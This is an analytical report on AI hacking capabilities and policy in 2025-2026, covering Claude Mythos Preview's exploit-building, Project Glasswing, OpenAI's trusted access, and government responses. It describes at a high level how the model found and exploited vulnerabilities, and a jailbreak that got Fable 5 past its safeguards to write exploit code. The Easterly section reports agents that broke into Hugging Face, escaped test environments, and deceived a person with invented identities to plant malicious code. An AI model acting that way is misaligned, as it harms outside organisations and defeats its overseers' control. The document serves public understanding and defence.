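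Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic competes with open models and Meta had released several, so both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, but those interests don't establish whether the campaign happened as described.

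The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, to show Washington what Beijing's hackers could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and easy to get. Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon had already used OpenAI's models, and there is no sign that either group wanted publicity.

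American politicians took Anthropic's account seriously. Two senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director about it on 2 December, and two House subcommittees heard from Anthropic and Google on 17 December. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, asked for fast, confidential channels for companies to tell the government and one another about new threats. He also wanted tighter limits on rivals' access to advanced AI chips, and Google's Royal Hansen called for more security standards for AI. The reporting channels were the easiest of these proposals to set up quickly, and they would be useful whether or not Anthropic was right about GTG-1002.

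### OpenAI's warning in December 2025

A week before that hearing, OpenAI had warned in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models were getting much better at hacking. The company said it was now planning as though each new model could reach a level it called "High." A model at this level could produce working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

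Its main evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw to obtain hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. GPT-5-Codex, released between the two, scored about 50 percent, according to the blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to a method that lets the model keep working on a long task without losing track of it.

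The score measures how often a model solves a challenge at least once in twelve attempts. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model that succeeded in a fraction *p* of single attempts would score 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². A score of 76 percent would then correspond to success in about 11 percent of single attempts, and 27 percent to about 2.6 percent. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so these are rough estimates. The twelve-attempt score is more relevant to a criminal who can fail eleven times without consequence than to a spy who may be discovered after the first few failures.

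On a separate test that counts only one attempt, the newer model exploited 80 percent of a set of flaws in web applications. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws fairly simple, and the company still judged the model too inconsistent for the "High" level. OpenAI also tested the model on simulated networks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four of the scenarios that both models attempted, all of which GPT-5 had failed. It also passed two of four new ones, got through a third partly by exploiting a mistake in the set-up, and failed the hardest. Like AISI's networks, these had no defenders, and they were also tidier than real ones.

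Stanford researchers let an AI agent called Artemis look for flaws in a real network at the university's engineering department, and it did better than nine of the ten human researchers who took part, according to Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills*. Axios judged that fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach.

OpenAI did not say when it expected a model to reach "High" cybersecurity risk. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), Fouad Matin of OpenAI said his main concern was how long models could now work on their own. He thought the brute-force attacks this allowed would be easy to catch "in any defended environment," but that does not cover a small water company with nobody watching its network. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, told SC Media that hackers were making more interesting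 use of AI but that people should not overhype the threat.

The warning came with a plan to give vetted defenders early access to stronger capabilities, an idea that Anthropic took much further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was better at cyber tasks but still fell short of the "High" threshold. OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to the model after that, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

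## April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead it offered the model to about 50 organisations, so that they could fix important software before similar models spread. The value of this head start depended partly on whether the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed.

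### What Anthropic reported

In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Another copy filtered out trivial findings, and human experts checked the most serious ones before Anthropic reported them to the software's makers.

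The oldest flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It allowed an attacker to crash a machine by connecting to it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

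Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. These would let it prove later that it had the documents in April, but they did not reveal what the documents contained. The count of serious flaws also relied on the model's own ratings. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of them. That is a good result, but the experts received the most serious reports first, so the rest may be less reliable.

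### The Firefox comparison

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, Mythos Preview started from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and made five attempts at each, or 250 in all. To succeed, it had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which code on a web page should never be able to do.

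The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier between a hijacked page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's machine. Almost all of them relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, the share of attempts ending in a full exploit fell from 72.4 percent to 4.4 percent (about 11 in 250), according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card. The figure of 181 against 2 therefore mostly measures how reliably each model could exploit two unusually useful flaws. Mythos Preview was still a large improvement, because it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

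The result also suggests that attackers and defenders with similar models may find the same flaws. Runs that started from different crashes kept arriving at the same two flaws, and in its other searches Anthropic gave each copy of the model a different file, partly to avoid finding one flaw hundreds of times. All these runs used one model, so models from different companies may find fewer flaws in common.

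Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched projects. That is a low success rate, but an attacker might need only one success.

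Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this skill at building exploits and combining them into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for limiting the release. The same skill makes late patching more dangerous. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Anthropic later tested the model on flaws Mozilla and Microsoft had already disclosed, and that the model produced its first demonstration exploit for Windows within 31 minutes.

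### Attacks on simulated networks

The strongest independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

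UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that the model performed about as well as its rivals on easier, isolated tasks. But small differences on single tasks compound over a long attack. If each step had the same chance of success, a model would need a success rate of about 96 percent per step to complete all 32 steps three times in ten. At 90 percent per step, it would complete them only about three times in a hundred.

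Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which simulated an industrial plant. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be luck, but no model had completed the industrial network before.

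Nobody was defending either network and the attacks began from inside, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. Those would include the systems of many small water companies.

### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Within two days, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely available. He had a commercial interest in this claim, because he works for AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. He tested eight smaller models, most of them open-weight, on the flaw Anthropic had emphasized most, which was a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. When given the relevant piece of code, all eight spotted the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of words), while Mythos Preview costs $25 per million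 input tokens.

The old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open-weight model worked out the whole problem, but most missed important parts of it, and one classified the code as secure.

The main weakness of the test is that Fort had already done the searching. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post, notes that sceptics cited his study widely even though the models had received detailed context and hints. A reader also found that one of the small models reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then published results for six models, each tested three times on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong. This makes the perfect score on the original code less impressive, because a model that flags almost all code as flawed will also flag the code that really is. If one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed and a model wrongly flags 5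 percent of the rest, somebody has to check about 500 false alarms to find the real flaw.

Fort acknowledged he had not shown that open models could find and exploit the flaw without help. None of the models came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to deliver its FreeBSD exploit. Several suggested alternatives, but he did not test them.

In *System Over Model*, AISLE answered part of the objection. It built a simple system around small models and had the system scan whole programs without being told where to look. The system found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, but the flaw was public by then, so AISLE knew what a success would look like. The new FreeBSD flaws that the system found and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed are better evidence.

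Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a more useful verdict by treating finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure how much the model had improved at finding flaws. Discoveries rose sharply after April, but so did spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

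Epoch AI's conclusion fits the evidence best, and it strengthens the case for limiting the release. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and they could do much of that with models already on sale. Carlini and colleagues advised organisations without Mythos Preview to start with Opus 4.6. Attackers need working exploits, and the new model's lead was largest in developing them. Keeping it from the public therefore held back attackers more than defenders, although defenders without it would have more false alarms to check.

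### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven named outside partners (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Nine were technology or security companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own programs and open-source ones for vulnerabilities, and test their own defences by simulating attacks.

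Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, enough for about 5,000 searches as large as the one on OpenBSD. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the reports, and promised to publish its findings within 90 days. It monitored partners' use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because building an exploit can be a legitimate way to check that a flaw is real.

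The stated reason for hurrying was that the capability would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use it safely. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and that it would shift its support to that work. By then its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, far more than had been repaired.

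In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people they affect is sensible if places are scarce, since one repair by a large software maker can protect every customer who installs it.

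### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI chose a more open approach. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that a programme begun in February would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants who proved their identity got versions of existing models that refused fewer security-related requests. Those who went through further checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work. It could, for example, analyse a program without its source code. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) extended the programme to a stronger model.

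OpenAI objected to the alternative, saying it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted objective criteria, applied automatically where possible, so that both a large company and a hospital's only security engineer could qualify.

The drawback is that an identity check establishes who somebody is but reveals much less about what they intend. If one in 1,000 approved applicants secretly worked for an attacker, a programme with 200 members would probably have no such applicants, while one with 5,000 would have about five. This comparison somewhat understates the risk in Anthropic's programme, because each of its partners is an organisation that may have many employees using the model.

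In practice the two programmes differed less than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI too at first limited its most permissive model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The policies also applied to models of different strength, and stricter limits are reasonable for a model that builds exploits more reliably. In October 2026 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by offering three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

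### Who was left out and who decided

All eleven named partners were American, and Anthropic conceded in June that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented in the first group. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Two hundred organisations are at most 0.2 percent of that number. A small water company loses little by not being able to search Microsoft's code, because Microsoft can search it better. Makers of obscure industrial software lose more without access, as do researchers abroad who study equipment that no American company uses.

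Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raised a second complaint, warning that limited releases and export controls could concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, while drawing money and attention away from patching and from replacing weak systems. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, took a more favourable view. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he compared Glasswing to the vulnerabilities equities process, by which the US government decides whether to report a flaw it has found or keep it for spying. He thought Anthropic was attempting a private and almost multinational version of that process. The programme disclosed that Buchanan advises Anthropic.

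Glasswing also lacked the accountability to elected officials that a government process has, at least in principle. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for the work. It did not have sole control over expanding access, however. In the spring the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint". The larger expansion in June followed weeks of work with the government.

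Critics also suspected that the announcement was advertising. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is telling customers how good it is, and Glasswing's partners would start paying once their credits ran out. But Anthropic gave up the income from a general release, and the British test and Epoch AI's analysis support its main claim about exploits. The suspicion is more justified for the claim about finding flaws, because the announcement gave the impression of a bigger advance than outsiders could confirm.

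### What governments made of the model

The US government was fighting Anthropic in court when the company announced the model. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk." Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing using the model in federal agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it. Axios also reported that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation.

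The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. It first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive uses, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, citing the same newspaper, adds that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The model could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers had any part in live operations. These claims rest on unnamed sources, but if they are true, a programme presented as help for defenders also equipped an intelligence service.

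This is hard to avoid because a search that finds flaws for Microsoft to repair can also find ways in for a spy. Buchanan expected a state with such a model to use it secretly, both to gather intelligence and to establish access to systems in advance. Glasswing makes that harder in one respect, because if the NSA and Microsoft search the same code with the same model, Microsoft may soon repair the flaws the NSA wants left open.

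Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* contrasted this with Beijing's public praise for open models. Chinese hospitals and power companies would still benefit when foreign software makers released patches, but they had no say in which programs Anthropic's partners searched first.

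In June the US government restricted access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to its consumer version, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* relays a Semafor report that officials acted partly because they feared a China-linked group had already gained access to one of the Mythos models. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic says the government never raised China in their talks about the restrictions. If such a group did gain access, Glasswing's partners had a smaller head start over China than Anthropic had planned.

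## June to August 2026: public warnings that only months remained

By June 2026, about 200 organisations had a place in Project Glasswing. Over the summer, intelligence agencies, AI companies and politicians tried to persuade everyone else to prepare without it. Most of them said that attackers would have comparable tools within months.

### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June six cyber officials from the United States and its four Five Eyes allies signed a joint call to action, which the NSA published. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and to do it sooner than the industry thought. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They addressed company boards and executives more than engineers, and asked them to do five things:

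1. Cut unnecessary connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be exposed.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can log in to critical systems, and check their identity properly.
5. Rehearse the response to an intrusion, on the assumption that some will succeed.

These five steps take very different amounts of time. A water company can take a pump controller off the public internet in a day and add a second login check in a few weeks, but replacing an old control system may take years. A company that began all five in June would still be running the old system when the months ran out, so it should isolate that system first and replace it later. The agencies did not say which step to take first, and they promised no new money or help.

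CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the officials cited no secret evidence and that most of their advice was decades old. The advice was still worth repeating, since many organisations have not followed it. The lack of evidence is a stronger objection, because readers could not tell whether the agencies knew something new or had only read the public tests. Those tests were enough to support the agencies' claim. CyberScoop estimated that open models were six to eight months behind the leading companies' models, which meant an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between October and December.

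Others gave shorter estimates. Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* estimated that defenders had three to five months from June before foreign adversaries could use such capabilities at scale. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American models. If China was only weeks away, most organisations had time for just the quickest measures on the list.

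### The open letter of 27 August

Two months later OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with more than 100 supporting organisations. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large security companies, Visa and Citigroup. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote, predicting that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months." They had requests for four groups:

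| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat defence as an emergency that gives way only to critical operations; fix the worst weaknesses; shield systems that cannot be patched; use cheap models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems |
| Security and technology companies | Test defences against frontier models; help operators of critical infrastructure install tools and check fixes; share intelligence about attacks |
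| Governments | Pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money; expand trusted access to models; coordinate recovery; impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Give defenders models, money and training; make AI agents traceable; report flaws privately and verify the fixes |

The letter did not commit its signatories to anything, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that it contained no deadlines or specific investments. The signatories suggested ways to measure progress, such as how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks, but set no target for either. Anthropic's promises when it launched Glasswing were much easier to check.

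Critics also objected to who was giving the warning. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo compared a developer that releases stronger models while predicting disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." Most of the security vendors on the list already sold AI products.

Gallagher accepted the technical premise. His more serious criticism was that repair in industrial plants is "glacial," so he doubted that defenders could use the window. Operators have to negotiate a time to stop the machinery and coordinate many devices, and a machine that fails to restart can cost a fortune.

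Much of the advice is sound even if the charge of self-interest is true. Diana Kelley, the security chief of another AI security company, argued that AI can be dangerous without new techniques, because it can find weaknesses that people missed and quickly combine known methods. Government agencies, which had no products to sell, had given similar advice in June. On 18 August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers of a kind found in water utilities.

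The signatories' interests are a reason to judge each of their requests separately. A hospital can remove unnecessary permissions, or isolate a machine it cannot patch, without buying anything from OpenAI. Before following the letter's advice to adopt AI tools, the hospital should ask for the evidence it would want from any supplier. The arsonist comparison is unfair to Visa and Citigroup, which do not sell frontier models. It is fairer to the developers, who control how quickly they release stronger models and did not offer in the letter to slow down.

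### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, before either warning appeared. Easterly (2026) recounts in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* that he had dropped an earlier version hours before he was due to sign it, because he worried it would hamper companies. According to the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, one major change between the two versions was that a voluntary government review of new models shrank from 90 days to 30.

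*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out how the review should work. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

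The review could shorten the defenders' head start if a developer held back a finished model while officials reviewed it. In the earlier invented example, defenders protected 74 percent of systems with a six-month lead, but would protect only 63 percent with five months. A developer could avoid this loss by letting officials review the model while its own tests were still running. The arrangement also gives the NSA, which has its own uses for such models, an early look at each one.

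Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It was to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings, and decide which repairs and patches should come first. This could prevent much duplicated work, but it does not solve the problem of slow repairs that Gallagher described. CISA was separately told to make security tools and services easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which came closer to addressing that problem.

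### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both for everyone.

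According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

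If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere everything the ban kept from them. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but CyberScoop also reported at the time that older and open models could do what Amazon had described. Officials may have had other reasons for the ban, such as the reported fear that a China-linked group had gained access to a Mythos model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune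 (2026).

In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access for testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, computing power for joint research and participation in the clearinghouse. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first.

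On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme was really compulsory licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system," but agreed with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration reportedly settled the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

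Acting early on incomplete evidence can do harm, as this episode shows. Some of the defenders the policy was meant to help lost their strongest model for two weeks, about 8 percent of a six-month lead. In the government's favour, the decision could be reversed quickly, and it was. With a published rule for judging jailbreaks, the matter might have been settled in days.

### Easterly's July signals and her weekly council

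Jen Easterly made the fullest comparison with September 11 in her August essay in the Oman Observer. Her evidence was that AI agents had recently done things their developers did not intend, and state hackers were not her main subject. An Anthropic agent had tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to deceive a person. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible.

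After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three in which its models had reached the internet and entered another organisation's systems, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same start-up, which may have left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

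These incidents are good evidence that agents can break into real companies without direction, but they aren't evidence about whether a government wants to cut off another country's water. They also call for different precautions, such as sealed test networks and closer monitoring inside AI companies. CNAS (2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, and its four priorities were research on making models behave as intended, managing risks inside AI companies, better information-sharing, and more government testing. A utility could benefit from all four and still be missing several security updates.

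The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal." Some experts thought a calmer response was justified, arguing in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that familiar security controls and policies could largely contain the risks. The possible mistake with the test environment supports their view, since it would be an ordinary error that is easy to fix. But several of the world's best-funded AI companies had failed to notice it, so having a fix is only partly reassuring.

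Easterly wanted the government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence on Chinese models. They would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation and discuss what to do if it were true. After each meeting, the council would produce a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge and concrete steps to take. The assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

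She thought this needed no new law or agency. While running CISA, she had helped build the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing companies shared information about threats with the government. In her view, the collaborative lacked a regular rhythm and someone with the power to act on what it learned.

The proposal sensibly addresses two of the problems of 2001: scattered evidence and no one in charge. A council that compared near misses might have quickly noticed that three companies used the same start-up. It might also have found, before anyone withdrew Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same things.

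But a group that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will usually find a false one. Suppose the council investigates one scenario a week, and one in 50 is real. If an investigation costs $1 million and finding a real threat saves $100 million, each investigation saves $2 million on average, twice its cost. If the council responded to every scenario by withdrawing a model at a cost of $20 million, it would spend far more than it saved. It should therefore order tests readily but be more cautious about measures that are harder to undo.

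Secrecy is a bigger weakness, because a classified paper for one official would not help a water engineer, just as the secret reports of 2001 did not help airport managers. Easterly's council would need to publish a usable version of its advice, but she did not mention this. The companies would also be helping to judge their own accidents, so the government would need its own technical staff to check their claims.

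Members of Congress later asked for parts of this. In October Senators Cantwell and Rounds called for federal standards and tougher testing of models, including whether they can escape a test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In a November letter, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the government's Super Intelligence Task Force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. That group would include many of the people Easterly had in mind, but its main purpose would be to repair systems.

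### How far the September 11 comparison holds

Members of the House Intelligence Committee applied the comparison more directly to foreign states. On 31 August they met at the memorial to Flight 93, the hijacked plane that crashed in Pennsylvania, to approve a bipartisan review of the 9/11 Commission's work. The chairman, Rick Crawford, said in a committee statement that the next strategic attack "may begin in cyberspace" and might target the power grid. Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, had told the committee that AI posed a challenge similar to the one the government failed to meet in 2001. He said the technology was advancing faster than institutions could adapt, and that this time private companies held the most important information.

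The House Intelligence Committee's proposals in its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) were milder than its language. Its recommendation on advanced AI was mostly that officials "carefully consider" how to prevent terrorists from using it to build weapons of mass destruction. The committee also recommended sharing more threat information with private companies, including those in water and energy. In *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report*, Gizmodo estimated that about a tenth of the review dealt with AI and complained that it had "a lot (and nothing)" to say on the subject.

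The warnings of 2026 were more specific than most of those in 2001. They described the method, named the kinds of target and gave a rough time limit, which Panetta and Coats had not done when they invoked September 11 in 2012 and 2018. They also included recommendations, so they resemble the Phoenix memo more than the brief Bush received in August 2001. But no one said which utilities were in danger, or how many attacks would count as "far more widespread," so it will be hard to judge whether the open letter's forecast came true.

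The 2026 warnings reached far more people than the secret reports of 2001, since anyone could read the Five Eyes statement. But advice to every organisation makes no particular person responsible for carrying it out. The executive order assigned tasks and deadlines to named officials, but it could not do the same for a private water company.

Preparing for cyberattacks also costs much more. One CIA officer could have asked for two names to go on a watchlist, whereas thousands of organisations each have to install a patch, and do it again when the next flaw appears. But most of the spending also protects against ordinary criminals, so less of it is wasted if no state attacks.

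In some ways the threat is easier to see than the September 11 plot was. The hijackers' plan was secret, and an airline had no means of testing whether it would work. Today researchers publish measurements of how well AI models can hack, and a company can hire someone to try the same methods on its own network. But a foreign government's intentions remain hidden, and Volt Typhoon showed that the access its hackers already have can be hidden too.

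The biggest difference is that September 11 was a single plot. Arresting a few of the right people in August 2001 might have stopped it. Arrests would not stop a state's cyberattacks in the same way, because a state that loses one way in can look for another. Complete prevention is therefore unrealistic, but defenders get repeated chances to learn, provided they can recover from the first serious attack. The House committee recognised this difference when it urged intelligence agencies to look for patterns across many small hostile acts as well as for a single large attack.

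The comparison is therefore a good argument for cheap precautions that existing organisations can take now, sharing reports of near misses, and putting someone in charge. It is a poor guide to what is lacking, because officials have been imagining a cyber catastrophe since the 1990s. Imagining it further will not help plants that cannot stop their machinery to install a patch.

It could also encourage the wrong kind of early action. The House committee wants to spot hostile campaigns sooner by using an approach that "lowers the bar on evidentiary proof" of a foreign government's plans. That is reasonable for patching a server or searching a network for intruders, where a mistake wastes some money and staff time. It would be dangerous as a standard for retaliation, because the same hidden access can be used for either spying or sabotage. The committee's own review says the SolarWinds hack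 "led to significant disruptions," although the Russians only used it to spy.

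## Autumn 2026: how far comparable capability had spread

The summer's warnings assumed a gap between the day one company's model can do something dangerous and the day almost anyone's can. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, named this gap the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She meant a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

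She argued that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching a given level of ability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore follow the best models by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep everyone from having a model that can attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

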